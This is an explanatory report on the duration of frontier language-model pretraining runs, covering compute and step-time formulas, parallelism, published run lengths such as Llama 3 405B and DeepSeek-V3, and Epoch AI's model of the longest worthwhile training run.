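# How long frontier pretraining runs take and how far they can be shortened

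## What determines the length of a training run

A large language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. A frontier pretraining run processes trillions of tokens on thousands of accelerators (chips built for this arithmetic, such as GPUs and TPUs) and usually takes between a few weeks and a few months. The wall-clock duration of a run is the calendar time from the first training step to the last, including pauses.

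Two formulas give the length of a training run. One starts from the total amount of arithmetic, and the other from the number of updates that must happen one after another. They agree for a finished run, but only the first suggests that adding chips is enough to shorten a run as much as desired.

### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six open models, sets out a typical sequence of training stages. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. In mid-training, the model continued next-token prediction on roughly 1.9 trillion further tokens, which the team had selected more carefully, in sequences that grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Post-training then improved particular skills through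 supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely.

The boundaries between these stages are not fixed. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team treated the extension to long sequences as continued pretraining, while the K2 Team classifies the same kind of work as mid-training. A published duration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers. It may also leave out the gaps between stages, as the K2 Team's training timeline does.

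The formulas for pretraining do not carry over to reinforcement learning, whose pace depends on how quickly the model can generate text and finish tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs, during which the model produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Some pretraining runs are no longer than that.

### What happens in one step

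A pretraining run is a sequence of steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using one batch of text. The batch size is the number of tokens in each batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, puts recent batch sizes at roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which the batch goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and the result becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the predictions. The chips compare these with the real next tokens to calculate the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, the chips calculate how the loss would change with each of the layer's weights. These values are called gradients. The chips also calculate how the loss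 would change with the layer's input, because they use that result to calculate the gradients for the layer before it.

At this point each chip, or group of chips, has gradients only for its own part of the batch, so the chips combine them over the network. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* points out that much of this exchange can happen while the backward pass is still computing gradients for earlier layers. The exchange therefore lengthens the step only when the network takes longer than the arithmetic. Finally, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights.

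Training steps must run in order because each one uses the weights updated by the step before it. The layers within a step must also run in order, since layer 40 takes the output of layer 39 as its input. The sequences in a batch can be processed independently until their gradients are combined, so thousands of chips can share one step. Because these chips work in lockstep, the whole job stops when any one server fails, as Foreman (2026) notes in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*.

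### How much arithmetic a run contains

Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives the total:

> total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six. In the forward pass, each weight is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass adds four more because it has two matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients of the layer's input. The rule works well in practice. For example, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, which is the figure Meta reports.

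The rule leaves out the extra work required by attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens in its sequence. This work grows with the length of the sequence. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, a page of documentation for a training library, puts attention at about 10% of the total work for sequences of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% for sequences of 128,000. The rule therefore suits ordinary pretraining but can badly underestimate the work needed for mid-training on long documents.

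For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. Many layers in such a model contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give a figure 21 times too high. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, can need more arithmetic per token than a much larger mixture-of-experts model. For example, the K2 Team's dense 32-billion-parameter model needs more than the same team's 375-billion-parameter flagship, which activates fewer than 24 billion.

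### Two formulas for the duration

The first formula divides the arithmetic by the rate at which the chips get through it:

> duration = total compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × effective training time)

Peak speed is the FLOP per second that a chip could reach if it computed without pause. It depends on the number format. For example, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second as the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 chip in a common 16-bit format.

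Utilization, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the share of that peak that goes into the model's own computation. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. MFU excludes this repeated work. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains that a chip with enough memory to skip the recalculation performs fewer operations, so a measure that counted every operation would give it a lower score even though it finishes sooner.

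Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that goes into progress the run keeps. *MoFa* (2025), a model of pretraining performance, calculates it as training time divided by the sum of training time and interruptions, which include start-up, recovery from failures and saving checkpoints (copies of the training state). After a failure, the run resumes from a checkpoint and loses the steps made since it was saved, on average half the interval between checkpoints. Engineers sometimes roll back to an older checkpoint after the training loss jumps, which discards more steps. The time spent on those steps also counts as lost.

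Utilization and effective training time are easy to confuse in published figures. Utilization normally describes a step that runs without trouble. If a developer instead reports average utilization over the whole run, including stoppages, multiplying it by effective training time counts the time lost to stoppages twice.

The second formula does not mention chips at all:

> duration = number of steps × time per step ÷ effective training time

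The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, counting only the steps that lead to the final model. MaxText shows that the two forms are equal, leaving interruptions aside, because utilization is the time a step would take at peak speed divided by the time it actually takes.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilization and 90% effective training time. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second while training, so the run would take 1.5 million seconds without interruptions. With interruptions, it takes 1.67 million seconds, or 19.3 days.

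With a batch size of 20 million tokens, the same run has 500,000 steps. Each step contains 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP and lasts three seconds, so the total is again 1.5 million seconds, or 19.3 days with the interruptions. The numbers are round but realistic. The K2 Team's flagship took 450,000 steps with batches of about 34 million tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* does a similar calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters and gets 44 days on 8,960 chips at 40% utilization, with no allowance for interruptions. At the batch size it mentions, about 4 million tokens, that run would take about 3.75 million steps of one second each.

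### Where the formulas part

In the first formula, the length of the run is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a hundred times as many chips would cut it to a hundredth, provided that utilization and effective training time stay the same. The formula sets no limit on this reduction. The second formula shows what meeting that condition requires. If the batch size does not change, the run still has 500,000 sequential steps, so the whole saving has to come from making each step shorter.

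| Chips | Duration by the first formula | Time per step this requires | Tokens per chip in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19.3 days | 3 seconds | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 9.6 days | 1.5 seconds | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 days | 0.3 seconds | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 hours | 0.03 seconds | 20 |

Suppose each step of this run must take at least half a second, for example because the chips need time to exchange data. The run then lasts at least 3.2 days. It reaches that limit with 60,000 chips, and adding more doesn't shorten it. In the first formula, the same limit appears as falling utilization, which is correct but doesn't show the cause.

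The developer could also cut the number of steps by using larger batches. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about half, as Foreman notes, until the batch reaches the critical batch size. Beyond that, a larger batch saves few steps and mostly wastes compute.

### Dividing a step among chips

Strong scaling means adding chips to a job of fixed size to finish it sooner. *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), a textbook by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the term only for the ideal case, in which throughput rises in proportion to the number of chips. How close a run comes to this ideal depends on how its developer divides the work of each training step among the chips, and there are four main ways to do so.

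Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The copies combine their gradients at every step, so they all make the same update and stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across chips, and each chip computes part of every layer. The chips must exchange partial results within each layer, so developers usually confine this method to small groups of chips with very fast links.

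Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different chips, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next. Developers split the batch into smaller portions so that the chips can work at the same time, but some chips are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

Expert parallelism places the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

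Large runs combine several of these forms of parallelism. The K2 Team trained its flagship model with tensor and expert parallelism among the eight chips of each server and data parallelism across servers. In the variant of data parallelism it used, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the others when it needs them. The team didn't use pipeline parallelism because it judged that the idle time would outweigh the memory savings.

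None of the four methods allows a step to begin before the previous one has ended, and with each method, adding chips leaves less work for each chip. If the hypothetical run uses sequences of 8,000 tokens, its batch holds 2,500 sequences, so data parallelism by whole sequences can use at most 2,500 groups of chips. Each group would have 4 chips if the run used 10,000 chips, 40 if it used 100,000, and 400 if it used a million. Those 400 chips would have to exchange partial results and complete the forward and backward passes within 0.03 seconds.

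## How long frontier runs have lasted

Llama 3 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, is one of the few frontier models whose developer has published the total compute, number of chips, speed per chip and GPU-hours. Even so, published accounts of its training time range from 54 to 89 days.

### The Llama 3 405B run

Meta's pretraining run for Llama 3 lasted longer than the 54 days people most often quote. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts the interruptions during a "54-day snapshot period" of pretraining, which Notebookcheck, a technology news site, mistook for the whole run. Meta's 16,384 GPUs each performed about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, so in 54 days without a pause they would have completed only 3.1 × 10^25 of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP the run needed.

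At the same rate, the full amount takes 67 days if we leave interruptions out of the first formula from the previous section. Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90%, so interruptions would extend this to 75 days at most.

GPU-hours provide a check on this, because they normally count all the time a job occupies the chips, including wasted time. Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. Dividing the compute by the GPU-hours gives an average of 342 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 86% of the speed Meta reports for steady training. Interruptions probably explain most of the shortfall. Some of the rest may come from the extension to sequences of 128,000 tokens, when each GPU ran at only 380 trillion FLOP per second. Meta describes the GPU-hours as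 the total for training each model, so they may also include post-training.

The same model card lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for the three Llama 3.1 models combined. Notebookcheck attributed all of those hours to the largest model, which would mean a run of 100 days on 16,384 GPUs.

Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of notable AI models, lists 89 days without explaining the figure. Meta may have used fewer GPUs for part of the run. Its paper lists "up to" 16,000 GPUs and also a configuration with 8,192. Three weeks on 8,192 GPUs and 68 days on 16,384 would total 89 days and about 30.84 million GPU-hours. That schedule is a guess, but it shows that a run of 89 days is compatible with 30.84 million GPU-hours. The run most likely lasted between 78 and 89 days, or 11 to 13 weeks.

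### Steps and time per step

Meta's run took roughly a million steps. For most of the run, each batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. At that size, training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 930,000 steps. Smaller batches early in a run raise the count. For example, if Meta had used half-size batches for the first fifth of the tokens, the total would have been about 1.1 million steps.

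One full-size step requires 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. This took 6.2 seconds on the 16,384 GPUs and 11.6 seconds on 8,192 GPUs, each of which ran slightly faster.

Dividing the run's full calendar length by the number of steps that led to the final model gives an average of 7.3 seconds per step if the run lasted 78 days, or 8.3 seconds if it lasted 89. Both averages are longer than 6.2 seconds because they include all pauses and repeated steps, as well as any time on a smaller cluster.

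Each step averaged only 1,024 tokens per GPU. Meta split the model across groups of 128 GPUs, using tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, and each group processed 16 sequences per step. Finishing the run in a week with the same batch size would require steps of about 0.65 seconds, assuming no interruptions.

### Other runs since 2020

The table below gives the compute and duration that Epoch AI lists for Llama 3 405B and eleven other language models. Dividing compute by duration gives the average rate at which the whole cluster did useful work, pauses included.

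| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Days | Average rate (10^18 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15* | 0.24 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95* | 2.6 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100* | 5.8 |
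| MegaScale production run | ByteDance | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21* | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104* | 1.2 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89* | 4.9 |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | 2024 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30 | 0.58 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90* | 45 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 | 0.23 |

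The asterisks mark estimates for runs whose developers have not published an exact duration. Epoch AI's list does not separate estimates from developers' own figures, so some of the other durations may be estimates too. The compute figures for the closed models are also uncertain, so their average rates are uncertain for both reasons.

Compute is a poor guide to how long a run took. Falcon-180B took 180 days and ByteDance's MegaScale run took 21, though both used almost the same amount of compute, because ByteDance's cluster ran nearly nine times as fast. Falcon-180B's average rate was about the same as GPT-3's, so its run, which used twelve times as much compute, lasted twelve times as long.

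From GPT-3 to Grok 3, training compute grew by a factor of about 1,100. Training time grew by a factor of six and the average computing rate by a factor of almost 190, so most of the increase came from faster clusters, which had more and better chips.

The table includes all six language models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP. Their durations range from 89 to 104 days, even though Grok 3 used about 30 times as much compute as Mistral Large. On these figures, developers enlarged their clusters about as fast as their runs, so each run took roughly three months. Five of the six durations are estimates, which weakens this evidence. If Epoch AI assumed a typical length for some of the closed models, part of the agreement would come from that assumption.

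The MegaScale run is better evidence of what developers could already do by early 2024. It lasted three weeks, well short of three months, and was larger than PaLM's run. But it was only about a tenth the size of the Llama 3 405B run, so it does not show that Meta could have finished that run in three weeks.

Faster clusters have since created room for shorter runs. At Grok 3's average rate, the arithmetic for Llama 3 405B would take less than ten days, and GPT-4's would take five and a half. However, these estimates use only the first formula. With Meta's batch size, each of Llama 3 405B's 930,000 steps would have to take 0.9 seconds instead of 6.2, and a cluster that sustains Grok 3's rate might not do so on a smaller model with smaller batches.

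### Have runs been getting longer?

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. Epoch counted a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out. It found duration estimates for 38 such models and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date. Repeating the fit on many random resamples of the models, a method called bootstrapping, gave a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5 for the annual growth factor.

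The institute's other published trend, 1.2 times a year, starts in 2010 and covers notable models of every kind, including image classifiers and game-playing systems, except those fine-tuned from existing models. The 1.4 figure is the relevant one for frontier pretraining.

The growth rate of 1.4 times a year doesn't describe the latest years of the data well. Epoch AI's early entries include 15 days for GPT-3, 32 days for Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) and 38 days for DeepMind's Gopher (2021). It estimates that GPT-4 then took 95 days. If the largest runs had kept lengthening at the same rate after GPT-4, the run for a model released in February 2025 would have lasted about 180 days. Grok 3, released that month, took an estimated 90 days.

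Most of the growth therefore seems to have come before GPT-4. A single straight line fitted to the whole period cannot show such a change, and its confidence interval doesn't account for the change or for any error that many of the estimates shared. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Its trend line would reach that length around 2027, but nothing in the table suggests that the largest runs were moving toward it by 2025.

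### Open models from DeepSeek-V3 onwards

The most recent model in Epoch AI's list came out in July 2025, so evidence about later runs has to come from the developers. Some developers of open models publish enough to work out, at least in part, how long their runs lasted.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, from December 2024, gives about 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which comes to 54 days. The match with Llama's 54 days is a coincidence. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3 405B. The run still took more than two thirds as long as the 78 days that Meta's GPU-hours imply, because DeepSeek used an eighth as many GPUs.

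DeepSeek's batches were also much larger than Meta's. *K2-Horizon* puts them at 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens. At that size, the run took some 235,000 steps of about 20 seconds each, a quarter as many sequential steps as Llama 3 405B for nearly as many tokens. For a developer with ample chips, the number of steps and the time per step matter more than the 54-day duration. DeepSeek had a small cluster and a long step, so a rival could shorten the step a good deal by adding hardware.

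The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter flagship falls between the two, with 450,000 steps. Its training used about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3's. Each second of average step time adds 5.2 days to a run with that many steps, so five-second steps would take 26 days, excluding interruptions. The team's smaller 32-billion-parameter dense model took more steps than the flagship, 1.1 million, because the team trained it on more tokens in smaller batches.

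The K2 Team calculated from its training logs that post-training its flagship model took 13.3 days, with 8.6 days for supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figure counts only the longest path, because the team trained several specialised versions of the model in parallel. A rival that repeated pretraining very quickly would still have to complete these stages.

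At the other extreme, Kimi's (2026) launch announcement for K3 gives the model's total number of parameters, 2.8 trillion, but not the number of chips, GPU-hours, training tokens or days. Kimi says the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time but does not give the number of active parameters, so the announcement does not provide enough information to calculate the compute either. Kimi claims that changes to the architecture, data and training recipe made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, an earlier model.

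### Runs that continue earlier runs

Counting days from the first step to the last assumes that a model has one pretraining run, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Kimi Team took Kimi K2, already pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so each round needed about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The duration of the second round alone would cover only half of K2.5's pretraining.

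The K2 Team also divided its flagship's pretraining, but less sharply. It kept the weights, changed the data mixture and discarded the optimizer state after 210,000 steps, then trained for another 240,000. The 450,000-step total includes both phases. If the team had released a model after the first phase, the second might have looked like a separate run of about half the total length.

A rival that starts from random weights and follows such a recipe exactly has to complete the rounds in order, but it does not have to wait as long between them as the original developer did, because it already knows what comes next. For a model like K2.5, the useful measure is therefore the total training time of both rounds. The time from the first training step to the release would overstate how long a repeat takes.

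### What developers of closed models disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI do not publish how long their current pretraining runs last, or enough about chips and GPU-hours for outsiders to calculate it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

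In December 2026, Anthropic published a curve of its models' pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. The curve doesn't show how long any of the models took to train.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less, according to a statement that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The 10^26 limit is only 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3 405B and less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. IT之家 reports that McCandlish gave the same limit and added that some of these models advanced the frontier of capabilities and that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

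The limit appears to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the limit covers post-training. If this second-hand account is right, the pretraining of these models took less than 10^26 FLOP, by a margin that depends on how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic using more compute for its largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 GPUs. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to about 25,000 GPUs and changed the assumed number format from 8 bits to 16. Chips of that generation perform 8-bit operations about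 twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same number of FLOP can take half as long in 8-bit. Guesses about the length of closed runs depend on assumptions like these about cluster size and number format.

Even if a run's compute were known exactly, its duration would depend on the cluster's speed. At the speed Meta achieved per GPU, 25,000 H100s would need 116 days for 10^26 FLOP, not counting pauses. At the average rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 3, the same compute would take 26 days. Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models in less than a month each if it had a cluster that fast and used all of it for each run, but it has not said how many chips it used.

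## Why developers choose runs of weeks or months

A developer with a fixed number of chips can put more compute into a model only by training for longer. Each extra month delays the release, and meanwhile the chips and algorithms in use fall further behind the best available. Developers weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of more compute, so the length of a past run mostly reflects that tradeoff and is weak evidence of how fast the run could have gone. Falcon-180B, for example, took 180 days because its cluster was slow, and getting a faster one would largely have required more money.

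### The longest worthwhile run

In *The longest training run* (2022), written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate the maximum worthwhile length of a training run. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, T, to finish the model. The developer picks a start date, S, spends the whole budget on chips that day and trains on them until the deadline. A later start leaves less time for training but lets the developer buy better chips.

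Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g per year, from an initial value H. The compute per dollar that the run has accumulated by the deadline is the speed at the start multiplied by the time remaining:

> compute per dollar = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Delaying the start by a day raises the speed by a fraction g/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365 × (T − S)). The delay pays as long as the first fraction is larger, which means as long as the remaining time exceeds 1/g. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the same answer:

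> optimum length = T − S = 1/g

Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips if the developer must choose the algorithms at the start. An algorithm that needs half the compute for the same performance is equivalent to chips that are twice as fast for the same price. The optimum length is therefore the inverse of the sum of the growth rates for chips and algorithms. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a threefold improvement each year is a rate of 1.10.

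The same result holds without a deadline. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a paper from 1999, considers a calculation of fixed size and finds the same critical length, 1/g, which was about 26 months at the pace of chip improvement it assumed. Waiting brings the finish forward only if the calculation would take longer than 1/g on today's hardware. Suppose 1/g is 8.6 months. A job that would take a year on today's hardware finishes soonest if it starts 2.9 months from now, but this saves only about two weeks. A three-month job is shorter than 1/g, so it finishes soonest if it starts at once.

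### Why the estimate fell from 15 months to nine

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware price-performance improved by a factor of 1.32 a year, which on its own gives an optimal run length of 3.6 years. For algorithms, they used Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Combining the two rates gives 14.6 months, which is the basis for the "14-15 months" in Epoch's headline. Sevilla and colleagues warned that progress in language models was probably faster than in computer vision.

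Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, repeated the calculation with newer inputs. Epoch AI now estimated that algorithmic progress was a factor of 3 a year (range 2 to 6) and that hardware price-performance improved by a factor of 1.35 a year (range 1.25 to 1.47). The natural logs of these factors, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to 1.40, and the inverse of that sum is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Including the uncertainty in both inputs gave a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The hardware estimate had hardly changed, so almost all of the reduction came from the higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

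### The optimum with newer estimates of progress

Later in 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were improving about twice as fast as that. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of six each year, which shortens the optimal run to 5.7 months.

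The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone. Ho and colleagues measured this on three generations of Llama models and got yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20. Their full range runs from 1, which means no progress and gives an optimum run length of 40 months, to 50, which gives 2.8 months.

Other methods give quite different rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor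 of 16 to 60 a year for the models that used the least compute to reach a given capability.

The table applies the formula to each of these rates, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year in every row. The last column compares a three-month run with a run of optimal length on the same budget, counting the benefit of better algorithms as extra compute.

| Source of the rate | Algorithmic progress per year | Optimum length | Effective compute of a three-month run |
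|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, pretraining only | 1.9× | 12.9 months | 50% of the optimum |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3× | 8.6 months | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 5.7 months | 84% |
| MIRI, low end | 16× | 3.9 months | 97% |
| MIRI, high end | 60× | 2.7 months | almost 100% |

The highest rates probably overstate the case for delaying pretraining. Waiting is worthwhile only for improvements that a developer must adopt at the start of a run, but Ho and colleagues and MIRI both include gains from post-training, which a developer can apply after pretraining ends. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and such models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

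Patel and Han avoid this problem, but their runs were almost four million times smaller than Llama 3 405B's. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little at small scale and more as compute grows, so a rate of progress estimated from such small runs is probably too low for the frontier. The optimal run length therefore seems likely to be between six months and a year.

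The best run length could be shorter if progress has sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. But loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms. *gw's Shortform* (gw, LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Catching up in this way would not change the long-run rate of progress, so it would give developers no lasting reason to shorten their runs.

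The last column of the table helps explain why developers might stop well before the optimum. At a factor of six a year, a three-month run gives up only 16% of the effective compute and finishes in about half the time. In the model, a one-week run would get about a tenth of the effective compute, so the developer would need nearly ten times the budget to make up for it. Such a run is still possible in the model, because it assumes that any number of chips can share the work.

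### Do developers choose this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, compares the model with 95 past runs. If researchers had been trading an early start against better hardware, longer runs should have used chips with less speed per dollar than shorter runs in the same year did. The data show no such pattern, except in 2016, which had only four runs. The average run used GPUs two and a half years out of date, which cost roughly twice as much for the same speed.

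The post also reports that people at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, find progress in hardware and algorithms too unpredictable to plan around. New chips come out only every year or two, so starting a run a few weeks later usually doesn't give developers better hardware. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how researchers chose the length of past runs.

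That conclusion is convincing for the runs in the data, but few of them resemble today's frontier runs. The post also reports the same tests on larger runs only, but the threshold was 10^20 FLOP, about 380,000 times less compute than Llama 3 405B used. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips has more reason to think about timing than a laboratory that uses whatever GPUs it already has.

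Epoch replies that the argument still gives an upper bound of roughly a year. It accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But a developer who also values an early release will choose a shorter run than the one that maximizes compute per dollar, so that length is still an upper bound. Even according to the critique, most of the model's bounds are plausible. The longest run in its data lasted six months, which contradicts only the tightest bound, 5.4 months.

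A more serious objection is that the model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, even though the chips remain useful afterwards. If the developer pays by the chip-hour, 1,000 chips for 100 days cost the same as 100,000 chips for one day. The best plan is then to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues accept this for rented chips, provided that the run needs only a small part of the capacity on the market.

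A very short frontier run would need a large block of compute at once, and that much may not be available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. That left plenty of capacity elsewhere, but not necessarily in a large enough block. A rival that already has ample hardware doesn't face this problem, so it has little economic reason to choose a long run. It would still be limited by how many chips can usefully share the work.

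### What else makes runs shorter or longer

Competition between developers favours short runs. gw infers that OpenAI's pretrained model Spud, from about March 2026, and the one behind the later Astra 6.2 were five to six months apart. At that pace, a run of more than six months would still be under way when its successor began. gw also notes that outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the largest runs. Delay is also costly when sales are growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, at an annualised factor of eight in 2026. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that runs could last more than a year if developers came to expect slower progress or slower growth in investment.

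The risk of a serious flaw also favours short runs. Sevilla and colleagues note that bugs sometimes force developers to discard a half-finished run. A developer that starts again after two months loses those two months, whereas a run with four times the chips would have reached the same point in two weeks. This advantage shrinks when runs are very short, because engineers need time to notice a problem. If they take a day, about 1% of the computation in a three-month run is at risk, compared with a third in a three-day run.

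The need to share chips, however, favors longer runs, because a run that uses only part of the fleet lets experiments continue. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for most of the rest. OpenAI's share is equivalent to about 35 days of computing on its entire research fleet. If one run could have used every chip efficiently, OpenAI could in principle have done all its final runs for the year in that time, but its experiments would have stopped meanwhile.

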